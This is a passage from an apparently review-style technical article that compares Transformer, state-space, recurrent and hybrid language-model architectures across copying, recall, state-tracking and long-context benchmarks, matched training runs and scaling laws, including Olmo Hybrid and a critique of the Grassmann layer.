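*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) tested copying. The model reads a random string such as "q d x a", then a special copy token, and has to repeat the string. On strings of up to 300 letters, Transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the best model with a fixed-size state. Other models were trained on strings of at most 50 tokens and tested on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately beyond that length, while a Transformer with a specially designed position scheme remained almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens.

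They also examined how that Transformer copies. If it looks up the last few tokens it wrote, as in the theorists' method, it should fail when the same sequence occurs twice. When they put duplicate sequences in the strings, accuracy held up for duplicates of up to four tokens and fell for longer ones. The trained model therefore seems to use this method, matching about five tokens at a time.

A more realistic test gives the model a phone book with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and asks for one person's number. Jelassi and colleagues ran it on existing Transformer and Mamba models trained on the same text. With 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity than Transformers of similar size, so this weakness did not show in their perplexity. In a related lookup task that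 gave the key before the text, newly trained Mamba models generalised perfectly to longer inputs.

### Tracking swaps

To test the predictions of their theorems, Merrill and colleagues trained a Transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid on short programs. A state-tracking example looks like this:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
a, c = c, a
a, e = e, a
assert a == ?
```

The first swap puts 2 in a and the second puts 4 there, so the answer is 4. The recall task gives a list of bits and asks for the bit at a given position. State-based recall combines the two tasks.

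| What grows | Transformer | Recurrent model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of swaps | Accuracy falls quickly | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |
| Length of the list | Near-perfect | 83% at 64 bits, 68% at 128 | Perfect |
| Both | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Essentially perfect |

The recurrent layers were Gated DeltaNet with the doubled β that allows negative eigenvalues. Without the doubling, the recurrent model scored 22 percent after 128 swaps, where guessing among five values gives 20 percent. The hybrid fell to 36 percent on the same task and to 57 percent on state-based recall, where guessing one of two values gives 50 percent. Accuracy on recall alone barely changed. These results closely match the theory that negative eigenvalues matter for swaps.

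The theorems explain less about the other failures. A list of 128 bits would fit into eight 16-bit numbers, so the recurrent model did not fail for lack of space. The limit on fixed-depth Transformers does not imply failure at 128 swaps either, because merging them in pairs takes only seven rounds. The training programs for the tasks with swaps also included checks that revealed the values of variables along the way, which is more help than a model usually gets from ordinary text.

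### Failing to represent and failing to learn

In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained models more than 3,000 times on recall and copying to find out whether recurrent models fail because they cannot represent a solution or because training does not find it. They paid particular attention to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Two-layer attention models solved multi-query recall across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and close to 100 percent in a narrow band. Arora and colleagues tried four rates for each design, so they could have missed that band. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on texts much longer than its vectors. Hyena still did poorly with short vectors, so tuning was only part of the explanation.

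The shape of the model mattered too, as their copying results show:

| Model | Layers | Entries per vector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Widening Mamba to match the Transformer's parameter count also enlarged its state, and the wider model solved the copying task completely. A researcher who had matched the count by adding layers instead might have concluded that Mamba can't copy.

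One successful run proves that a design can represent a solution, but proving that it can't requires a theorem, no matter how many runs fail. The counting argument about copying does not rule out success on strings as short as these. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Transformers and state space models differ mainly in how easily they train. Their results support this for short texts, but on long enough texts the state space model's memory limit applies however well it is tuned.

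Being hard to train is also a real disadvantage, because few groups can afford to repeat a large run at many learning rates. Some recurrent designs avoid this difficulty. In one-layer tests with vectors of up to 256 entries, DeltaNet was about as robust to the choice of learning rate as attention normally is. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that the decay in Mamba and Mamba-2 weakens the training signal from distant tokens, a problem that DeltaNet's update largely avoids.

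### Canon layers and the ranking of designs

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that one-layer attention failed the recall test at every width they tried. In one comparison, adding a short convolution raised its score from 2 percent to 99 percent. Given "A 4 … A ?", the model should output 4, but the causal mask prevents the first A from attending to the 4 after it. Normally, one layer has to copy A into the position of the 4 so that a later layer can search for A and find the 4 there. The convolution does this copying, so a single attention layer can do the search.

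Allen-Zhu developed this kind of local mixing into a component called a Canon layer:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ∘ hₜ + w₁ ∘ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ∘ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ∘ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned weights, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If w₁ is 0.5 and the other weights are zero, an entry of 1 that follows an entry of 4 becomes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Canon layers can go in up to four places in each block and increase the parameter count by less than half a percent.

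Allen-Zhu tested them on five tasks meant to be harder than recall. In one, the model is given links in random order and must follow several of them without writing down the steps. With the links B→A, C→D and A→C, three steps from B lead to D. Another task requires arithmetic with remainders. For example, (3 × 9) + (7 − 2) is 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. In the other three, the model must list everything an item depends on, memorise invented biographies, or generate sentences from an artificial grammar.

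In the first comparison, the largest Transformer answered 93 percent of four-link questions correctly on the smallest graphs. Mamba-2 scored 43 percent, and gated linear attention, which is linear attention with learned decay, scored 19 percent. On the longest arithmetic problems, Mamba-2 led with 87 percent, against 33 for the Transformer and 22 for gated linear attention. But Mamba-2 includes a short convolution that the other two models lacked, and when Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba-2 fell to the level of gated linear attention. With Canon layers added, gated linear attention could follow four links instead of one and roughly matched Mamba-2 overall. Transformers also improved, and when every design had Canon layers, Transformers could follow about twice as many links as the linear models.

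The original ranking of the linear models therefore depended largely on which of them had a convolution. All models trained for the same number of steps, and Allen-Zhu cautions in the full version of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) that the scores measure how quickly a design learns a skill, not whether it can learn the skill at all.

*Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) provides separate evidence that local mixing matters this much. It describes convolutions whose weights depend on the text. In 300-million-parameter models, Mamba-2 with these convolutions performed about as well as Gated DeltaNet with ordinary ones. Changing the convolution therefore made about as much difference as changing the recurrent layer, though the two designs are not necessarily equal, since Mamba-2 had the better convolution. The effect depends on the task. When Okpekpe and Orvieto removed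 the convolution from a one-layer Mamba, its recall score fell only from 99 to 98 percent.

In *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested whether the small-task results hold for larger models by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet outperformed gated linear attention at every size. With them, gated linear attention matched Gated DeltaNet and outperformed Mamba-2. An 8-billion-parameter Transformer with Canon layers and rotary position information in only a quarter of each head's entries needed about 30 percent fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score. Allen-Zhu invented Canon layers and so had an interest in the outcome, but trained every configuration, including the baselines, at its two or three best learning rates.

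Allen-Zhu (2025) rejects associative recall and copying as too shallow to test a design properly. Yet recall was the clearest weakness of the large linear models, which matched or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks but could not reliably retrieve a birth year from 500 tokens of text. Two-step questions were too hard to separate the designs, because almost every model scored close to chance.

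### Long Range Arena

Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks from 2020, did much to establish state space models. Its inputs run from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. They include film reviews read letter by letter, images read pixel by pixel, and nested lists such as

[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0 [MEDIAN 1 5 8 9 2]]

where the answer is 5. In PathX, the hardest task, the model has to trace paths in an image of 16,384 pixels. The original Transformer averaged 53.66 percent and did no better than chance on PathX. Early efficient versions of attention scored between 47 and 54. Then S4 reached 86.09, including 96.35 on PathX, and this lead of more than 32 points became a prime argument for new designs.

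All these models had started from random parameters and learned only from the labelled examples. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict text. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) added a similar stage using only each task's own training set. In the masking version, they hid part of each input, such as half the pixels of an image, and trained the model to fill in the missing part, then trained it on the labels.

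| Model | Labels only | Pretrained on the task's inputs first |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.66 | 81.34 |
| Transformer, larger, with rotary positions | 74.28 | 86.21 |
| S4 | 86.09 | 86.75 |

A larger Transformer with a newer position encoding reduced S4's lead to about 12 points even without pretraining. When both models were pretrained, the lead was about half a point. Amos and colleagues trained the label-only models until they stopped improving, and pretraining still gave significant gains when both methods used the same computation. They also found that a much simpler linear recurrent network could match S4 after pretraining, so most of S4's designed structure was no longer necessary.

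The original scores fairly measured how well each design learned from a small labelled dataset without pretraining, but they did not reliably predict performance in language modelling, where models are always pretrained and S4 turned out to be weak.

S4 was still more efficient. On PathX, full attention was too computationally demanding, so the Transformer could attend only within blocks of 4,096 tokens and their neighbours. It could not handle a version with 65,536 pixels, on which pretraining raised S4's score from 68 to 87 percent.

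### Needles in haystacks and RULER

Developers of models for long texts often report results on a needle-in-a-haystack test. The model must answer a question about one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack). For example, the needle might be "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the haystack might be a set of unrelated essays.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a broader benchmark of 13 tasks in four categories:

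- Retrieval tasks hide several needles, some of them decoys that differ only in their key.
- Tracing tasks scatter statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text and ask for every variable equal to 12345.
- Aggregation tasks ask for the most common words in a long list.
- Question-answering tasks bury the relevant paragraph among others.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all scored almost perfectly on the simple needle test, but almost all lost a lot of accuracy on RULER as the texts grew longer. Developers advertised every model as supporting at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half the models scored above the threshold at that length. The threshold was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small older model, on 4,000 tokens. RWKV and Mamba, in the versions available at the time, were far behind the Transformers.

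In a simple needle-in-a-haystack test, the needle is easy to find because the question repeats its wording and nothing else in the text resembles it. The model doesn't have to combine facts, choose between similar statements or detect that a later passage corrects an earlier one. Real tasks may also require many facts at once. If a model finds each fact 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the facts in a set of twenty only about 36 percent of the time.

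Needle scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same DeltaNet model almost always found a passkey but usually missed a number hidden in a text half as long.

RULER scores also need careful interpretation, because a developer can train a model on the benchmark's own tasks. *Q-RAG* (2025), a paper on a retrieval method, compares its results with RULER scores for Titans, ATLAS and Mamba-2, and notes that those models had been fine-tuned directly on RULER. Such scores show that a design can learn these tasks when trained on them, but they are weak evidence of how well a general-purpose model would handle a long document without that training.

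## Training runs matched in size, data and compute

Artificial tasks can show that a design lacks an ability, but not how much that ability matters in ordinary text. To find out, researchers train language models that differ only in their design and compare their losses and benchmark scores. These comparisons are expensive. Allen-Zhu estimates that training one 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. Good designs also perform so similarly that a small mismatch in training can hide a real difference or create a false one.

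### What has to match

Data can matter more than architecture. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia results in which 8-billion-parameter models trained on one web collection scored 3 points higher than models trained on a second, and 7 points higher than models trained on a third. By comparison, Canon layers raised the average score of Allen-Zhu's Transformers on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. If a new design is also trained on newer data, its advantage can therefore seem several times larger than it is.

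Recurrent layers often have more parameters than attention layers of the same width, so replacing attention layers one for one can produce a larger model. Models of the same total size can also differ in how their parameters are distributed. The recurrent layer has a third of each block's parameters in standard gated linear attention and half in standard Gated DeltaNet, whose state is also 1.5 times as large. Allen-Zhu matched the parameter shares and state sizes before comparing the two. Otherwise, an apparent advantage of the delta rule might only have come from the larger state.

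Comparing designs at equal numbers of training tokens favors a design that needs more operations per token or has slower kernels, because the comparison ignores the extra GPU time it uses.

Tuning effort usually favours the new method. Designers of new optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes, have reported savings of 29 to 50 percent over the standard one. According to Allen-Zhu, Wen and colleagues re-tested one leading family of optimizers against well-tuned baselines and found savings of at most 9 percent in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu's plain Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's, although both had 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. That gap is larger than the one between Allen-Zhu's Transformers with and without Canon layers.

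Scores also fluctuate during training. In Allen-Zhu's runs, MMLU accuracy moved by 2 to 3 points from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. Canon layers improved the final score of the 8-billion-parameter Transformer by only 1.8 points, so Allen-Zhu compared whole training curves. On the 13-benchmark average, the worse of two runs with Canon layers beat the better of two runs without them in all four combinations of model size and token count, which is much stronger evidence than one pair of final scores.

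A mismatch matters less when we know which model it favours. Allen-Zhu's linear models took two to three times as many training steps as the Transformers, with smaller batches, and the smaller linear models also trained on longer texts. Both differences favour the linear models, so they can't explain why those models correctly recalled a fact stated 500 tokens earlier only 72 to 98 percent of the time, while the Transformers did so at least 99.5 percent of the time. But they could explain part of the linear models' small lead on standard benchmarks, such as 68.0 for an improved Gated DeltaNet against 66.9 for the plain Transformer at 8 billion parameters.

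### Earlier comparisons

Narang and colleagues (2021) tested many published modifications of the Transformer in one codebase and found that few improved its performance. Tay and colleagues (2022) trained ten designs at several sizes and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. These results imply that an inventor's own comparison at a single small size is weak evidence that a new design is better.

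Waleffe and colleagues (2024) made the first well-known comparison at a larger scale. They trained Mamba, Mamba-2, Transformer and hybrid models of 8 billion parameters on the same data. The pure Mamba models did well on many benchmarks but lagged behind the Transformer on tasks that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. The hybrid, which had only a few attention layers, beat the Transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks in the study. Newer recurrent layers such as Gated DeltaNet still lacked a comparison of this kind.

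### Olmo Hybrid and its headline result

Olmo Hybrid (2026) was meant to fill that gap. Its developer, the non-profit research institute Ai2, had already released Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer, along with its data and training code. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention over the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the rest use full attention. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, kept the full-attention layers and trained the resulting model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

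A direct swap would have produced a model with 7.7 billion parameters that trained about 4 percent more slowly than Olmo 3. Ai2 removed two of the 32 heads and narrowed the model accordingly, which reduced it to 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and made it slightly faster. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* points out that savings in tokens therefore correspond roughly to savings in computing time.

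Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's final MMLU score with 49 percent fewer training tokens and matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35 percent fewer. On six other benchmarks, it needed 19 to 58 percent fewer tokens.

These percentages are large partly because a model improves very slowly late in training. Merrill and colleagues describe the loss with a scaling law, a formula that predicts it from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

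L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For their Transformers they estimated E = 1.65, A = 108.8, α = 0.252, B = 83.5 and β = 0.213. With 6.8 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.65, 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 2.17. Halving the tokens raises the last term by about 0.025, from 0.16 to 0.18. The final losses of the two models, 2.17 and 2.14, therefore differ by about as much as a twofold difference in data would produce.

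The same arithmetic magnifies confounds, which are other differences between the runs that could produce the result. By this formula, Olmo Hybrid's 3 percent more parameters would save about 7 percent of the training tokens, a small but not negligible part of the 35 percent saving.

### How closely the two runs matched

Olmo Hybrid also used an improved data mix developed for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had used an older one. Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training when they tried the older mix, so the data probably don't explain the whole gain. They don't report a full run on the older mix, which would show how much the data contributed. The learning-rate schedules differed too, mostly late in training.

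The two models were less closely matched in midtraining, a shorter stage on selected high-quality data. Olmo Hybrid had more carefully filtered data and batches twice as large, and its developers merged the results of two separate runs. Most of these changes came from what the team had learned since training the smaller Olmo 3, so they probably favour the newer model. The table gives Olmo Hybrid's score minus Olmo 3's, in points.

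| After | Maths | Code | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Other question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | +3.7 | −2.5 | +3.4 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| Midtraining | +1.4 | +0.8 | +3.6 | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| Training on long texts | +0.5 | +1.5 | +3.8 | +2.2 | +0.4 |

The multiple-choice gains are consistent across all three stages, but the code results are less convincing. Merrill and colleagues use theorems about evaluating code to argue for hybrids, yet code was Olmo Hybrid's weakest area after pretraining, the better-matched stage. The model moved ahead on code only after midtraining, and it remained slightly behind on LBPP, a coding test that Olmo's developers had kept out of their design decisions.

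The Olmo Hybrid experiment compares Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention, so it doesn't show that Olmo Hybrid would beat a Transformer with full attention in every layer. The choice of baseline matters most on long texts, where Gated DeltaNet's recurrent state can carry information from beyond the window.

Long texts produced the largest reported gain, 14.1 points on RULER at 64,000 tokens. Much of it came from a change in method:

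| Model | Method for extending to long texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

YaRN rescales the rotations that mark position in the attention layers, while DroPE removes them. With YaRN in both models, the gain at 64,000 tokens is 6.0 points. The other 8.1 points come from switching Olmo Hybrid to DroPE. Merrill and colleagues expected DroPE to suit hybrids, but they don't report results for Olmo 3 with DroPE, so it is unknown how much more DroPE helps the hybrid. The 6.0-point gain is also a rough estimate, because they report a score of 67.8 for Olmo 3 at this length, instead of 70.9, in a separate comparison with other released models.

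### What the scaling laws establish

Smaller experiments allowed a closer match. Merrill and colleagues trained Transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven nominal sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with identical data and optimizer settings. In each run, they lowered the learning rate to zero at five points, between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter, and measured the loss at each. This gave 35 measurements for each design from seven runs. Identical settings do not ensure that each design is tuned equally well, because the best learning rate for one may not suit another.

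When Ai2 estimated all five constants of the scaling law freely, the results favoured the hybrid but were very uncertain. At 7 billion parameters, Ai2 projects that a Transformer needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.91 to 3.47. A ratio of 1 would mean no saving. At 70 billion parameters, the estimate is 1.89, with an interval of 0.71 to 5.81. Of the six model sizes projected, only the 3-billion-parameter model has an interval entirely above 1. Ai2 acknowledges that the differences between the freely estimated constants are not statistically conclusive.

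To reduce the uncertainty, Merrill and colleagues set both exponents to 0.22 for every design and estimated only E, A and B. The hybrid then had a clearly lower B, 83.7 against 94.9, and the intervals don't overlap. They consider this their most robust result. But the intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats all 35 measurements as independent. Each run supplied five of them, so chance variation in a run affects all five.

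In this second fit, the Transformer also has the lower E, 1.55 against 1.58. The hybrid's advantage from B shrinks as the number of tokens grows, but the difference in E remains. For 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.15 for both designs. So although this fit shows a statistically clear difference, it predicts no advantage for the hybrid at the scale of Olmo Hybrid. The first fit does predict an advantage, but is too uncertain to establish it.

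The free fit predicted the final losses of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 percent, even though it was based on much smaller ones. But its error for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.7 percent, about as large as the difference between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid.

### The ranking in the small runs

Merrill and colleagues used the same kind of runs to choose the hybrid's design. The scores below measure prediction loss on benchmark text in bits per byte, so lower is better. This unit doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

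| Design | Score at nominal 760 million | Score at nominal 1 billion | Actual parameters at nominal 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, 3:1 | 0.717 | 0.669 | 1.48 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.722 | 0.677 | 1.55 billion |
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 | 1.28 billion |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2, 3:1 | 0.732 | 0.698 | 1.39 billion |
| Mamba-2 only | 0.750 | 0.718 | 1.42 billion |

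Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a newsletter article by a member of the Olmo team, gives the order at 1 billion parameters as the overall ranking and reports that the gaps persisted at larger scale. But the Mamba-2 hybrid beat the Transformer at all six smaller sizes and lost only at the largest, so a team that stopped at 760 million parameters would have ranked the two in the opposite order. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's lead over the Transformer also fell from 0.030 to 0.013 between the last two sizes. With only one run per design and size, this drop could be a trend or noise.

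The hybrid also had more parameters than the Transformer, by 16 percent at the largest size and 41 percent at a nominal 370 million. The scaling laws account for this difference, but the ranking doesn't. The finding that the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the Transformer at the largest size is more secure, because it did worse despite having more parameters.

The ratio and placement of attention layers made less difference. Hybrids with one recurrent layer per attention layer scored 0.674 and those with seven scored 0.675, both ahead of the Transformer. Spreading the attention layers evenly gave 0.669, and concentrating them in the middle of the network gave 0.672. These gaps are too small to show which arrangement is best from single runs.

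### Does expressivity explain the gain?

Hybrids can solve some formal problems that Transformers can't, but it isn't obvious why this should help with general-knowledge questions. Merrill and colleagues propose an explanation based on an existing theory of scaling laws. The theory treats language modelling as a very large number of small, separate tasks, a few common and most rare. In this theory, a model learns each task suddenly, once it has seen enough relevant tokens, and these many sudden improvements add up to a smooth fall in average loss.

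They add the assumption that each design can express only some of the tasks. A model can still approximate an inexpressible task, for example by memorising common cases, but this takes more data or parameters, or leaves a higher loss. If the only penalty is that an inexpressible task needs T′ tokens where an expressible one needs T, and a share ε of tasks is inexpressible, then B is proportional to

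(1 − ε) T^β + ε T′^β

Suppose a tenth of the tasks are inexpressible and need 16 times as many tokens. With β = 0.22, B is 0.9 + 0.1 × 16^0.22, or about 1.08, times its value for a design that can express every task. Because the exponent is so small, compensating for that 8 percent increase takes about 44 percent more training tokens. A modest gain in expressivity could thus greatly reduce the data needed, even on benchmarks unrelated to swaps or code.

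The argument is coherent, but it assumes what most needs testing, that expressible tasks are easier to learn and that ordinary text contains many tasks that only hybrids can express. The small runs offer one direct test, in which the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did just as well at language modelling without the negative eigenvalues it needs for tracking swaps. At the largest size, it scored 0.667 without them and 0.669 with them. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, though a layer without negative eigenvalues might have other expressivity advantages that nobody has proved yet.

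Another possible explanation is training stability. Sudden jumps in gradient size became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained, but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid. Local mixing may also contribute, since Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers contain short convolutions over four neighbouring tokens, which Olmo 3 lacks. With the similar Canon layers, Allen-Zhu's Transformer needed about 30 percent fewer training tokens. Local mixing can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2 layers also have such convolutions and the Mamba-2 hybrid fell behind. Training Olmo 3 with short convolutions added would show how much of the 49 percent saving remains.

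### Results after post-training

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions. Merrill and colleagues applied much of Olmo 3's post-training procedure to Olmo Hybrid, with mixed results. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition (55.2 against 57.6). The AIME gap was wider in the final versions, which answer without a long chain of reasoning first. There the hybrid scored 10.2 and Olmo 3 scored 20.4. The hybrid also scored 12 points lower than Olmo 3 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 13 points higher on a test of chat quality.

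Here the tuning probably disadvantages the hybrid, because its developers had designed the procedure for Olmo 3. Many of the training examples come from stronger "teacher" models, and Interconnects suggests that a different architecture may need different teachers. That is a guess, and the results could equally reflect a real weakness in extended reasoning.

Immature software also reduced the hybrid's savings when generating text. Rounding errors can accumulate in a recurrent state as the model updates it thousands of times, and benchmark scores fell sharply unless the team switched off a standard speed optimisation. In a test at 32,000 tokens on an eight-GPU machine, the hybrid produced 1,422 tokens per second with the optimisation on and 1,066 with it off, compared with 1,247 for Olmo 3. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers restored scores to a similar level with the optimisation on.

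The effect on total compute is less clear. Merrill and colleagues project that generating the text for a full reinforcement-learning run at this length would take 58,900 GPU-hours even with the slower setting, against 73,800 for Olmo 3, because the hybrid needs less memory and so fewer GPUs can handle the same batch. Interconnects instead concludes that this kind of training currently takes more compute for the hybrid. Olmo 3 is also an easy baseline to beat on memory use because, unlike many Transformers, it doesn't share keys and values between attention heads.

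### Which tokens each model predicts better

An average loss doesn't show where one model predicts better than another. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same prose, code and markup and subtracted the hybrid's loss from the Transformer's at every token. If the Transformer gives the correct token a probability of 0.50 and the hybrid gives it 0.52, the difference is ln(0.52/0.50), or about 0.04.

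The hybrid did better on most types of token. Its average lead was 0.038 on content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 0.024 on function words such as "the" and "of". This difference remained after Li and Merrill controlled for word frequency, difficulty and several other factors. The lead was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and it almost vanished where a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared in the text. In both cases, attention can retrieve the answer from earlier text.

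Results on three artificial tests were similarly divided. In the first, the text introduces a man and a woman with different roles, continues with filler, then mentions one of the roles, and the model must choose "he" or "she". The hybrid usually did better. It also did better on the second test, which required recalling which of two people or things had a given attribute. The Transformer scored below chance on that test at some distances. A model that had only forgotten the answer would score at chance, so the Transformer must have had a systematic bias toward the wrong answer. On the third test, closing a bracket opened earlier, the Transformer did better at every distance from 32 to 1,024 tokens.

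Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of who has what and what has changed as a text proceeds. This fits the theory, but they present it as a hypothesis. They compared the final released models, which also differ in training data, and better data could improve the prediction of content words without improving tracking.

Three 1-billion-parameter models trained on matched data provide a cleaner check. Over all tokens, the Transformer's and the hybrid's losses differed by at most about 0.06. On non-repeated tokens from the ten word classes that had most favoured the hybrid, the largest difference was about 0.12. A larger gap was likely because those classes were chosen for the hybrid's earlier lead, but finding it in separately trained models suggests that the pattern is real. A purely recurrent model roughly matched the Transformer over all tokens, but its loss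 was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than either other model's on tokens that completed a repeated five-token phrase. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) concludes that overall loss is too blunt a measure for comparing such designs.

### Where the matched studies agree

Other groups have reached compatible results with different recurrent layers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck and colleagues, some of whom had invented xLSTM, compared this purely recurrent design with Transformers at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same training compute, and that its advantage grew with the length of the text. But a lower average loss doesn't rule out the weakness in copying that Li and Merrill found in their recurrent model.

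*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covers hybrids more broadly, with 72 models of 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and six kinds of recurrent layer. Changing the share of attention layers barely affected general language modelling, but more attention clearly improved recall. The study recommends three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer, a range that includes Olmo Hybrid's ratio. The recurrent layer that worked best alone was not always the best one in a hybrid.

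Like the Olmo results, these studies and Waleffe and colleagues' comparison show that a hybrid in which a minority of layers use attention can predict text about as well as a Transformer, and often better. They and Allen-Zhu's retrieval tests also support keeping some attention for recall.

There is less agreement about the recurrent layers themselves. Pure Mamba-2 scored worse than the Transformer in the Olmo team's runs at 1 billion parameters, but slightly better in Allen-Zhu's at 8 billion. The two sets of runs used different benchmarks, and Allen-Zhu's training conditions favoured Mamba-2. Merrill and colleagues attribute Gated DeltaNet's success mainly to expressivity, while Allen-Zhu suspects, from comparisons with Canon layers, that the delta rule mostly helps a model use the last few tokens.

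## Re-testing the geometric claims

Several groups have compared recurrent layers and hybrids with Transformers in matched runs of up to 8 billion parameters. There is much less evidence for geometric designs, and most of it comes from small models trained by the designs' inventors. Outside groups have checked some of these results, including those for the Grassmann layer that Zhang proposed as a replacement for attention.

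### The Grassmann paper's own scores

Zhang trained small language models on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million words. The Grassmann models had the same structure as the Transformers except for the layer that mixes tokens. The scores are the best perplexities on validation text, which the models did not train on.

| Layers | Tokens per block of text | Transformer | Grassmann | Gap |
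|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 248.4 | 275.7 | 11.0% |
| 6 | 128 | 253.6 | 282.3 | 11.3% |
| 12 | 256 | 235.2 | 261.1 | 11.0% |

Zhang concludes that the gap narrows as models get deeper, but these figures show no narrowing. The paper's discussion pairs the scores differently from its table. It compares 282.3 with 248.4, a gap of 13.6 percent, and 275.7 with a range of 241.0 to 253.6, though 241.0 is not in the table. The 12-layer models also used blocks twice as long, so depth was not the only change.

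All these models predict poorly, with perplexities above 230. Of the roughly 13 million parameters in the six-layer models, 7.8 million belong to the table that converts tokens into vectors. Models this weak probably rely mostly on word frequencies and the last few words, so removing attention worsens their predictions less than it would for a model that can use distant text.

Zhang's other experiment used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The Grassmann version classified 85.38% of the test examples correctly and the attention version 85.11%, a difference of about 27 examples out of 9,824. On the validation set, the difference was about 5 examples.

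A gap of 27 is well within sampling error. Each version made more than 1,400 mistakes. The gap would exceed two standard deviations only if there were fewer than about 180 examples that one version got right and the other got wrong.

Both versions still relied on attention. They were small classifiers, called heads, on top of DistilBERT, a compact Transformer whose attention layers had already moved information between tokens. A third head that did no mixing would have shown whether the task required any mixing beyond DistilBERT's.

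### How far the layer can reach

The Grassmann model has a reach of 96 positions in six layers if every layer uses every offset up to 16, but the paper does not specify whether this is the case. If each layer uses one offset, information can travel only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 43 positions. The schedule for the 12-layer models lists each offset twice, which suggests one per layer and a reach of 86. The last token in a block of 256 would then receive no information from the first 169 tokens.

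The Grassmann layer's compute grows only linearly with text length, but so does that of any layer that reads a fixed number of earlier positions, including attention restricted to the latest 16 tokens. This weakens linear growth as an argument for the Grassmann layer. The layer should therefore be compared with sliding-window attention and short convolutions with the same reach, but Zhang compared it only with full attention.

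Long texts would also require a different design. With offsets of at most 16, a model needs 2,048 layers to connect the two ends of a 32,768-token text, and twice as many for a text twice as long, so total computation again grows quadratically with length. A model with offsets that double from 1 to 16,384 would need only 15 layers, and its computation would be proportional to n log n for a text of n tokens. But information from a distant token might pass through as many as 15 layers, each of which compresses it to 32 numbers. Zhang tested only up to 256 tokens, so the claimed advantage on long texts remains untested.

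### alphaXiv's reproduction

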